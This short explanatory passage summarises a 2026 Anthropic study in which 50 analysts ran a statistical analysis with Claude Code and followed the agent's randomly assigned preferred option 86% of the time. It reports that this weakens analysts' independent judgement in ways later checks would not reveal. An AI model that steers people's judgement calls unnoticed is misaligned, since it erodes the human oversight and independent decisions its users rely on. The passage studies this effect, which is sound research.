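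Some professional decisions have no single correct answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If there were two options and the agent had no influence, the analysts' choices would match the agent's about half the time. Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since more than one choice can be reasonable. But an analyst who approves the agent's choice may not have made an independent judgement, and checking the calculations afterwards would not show that another reasonable choice might have led to a different conclusion.
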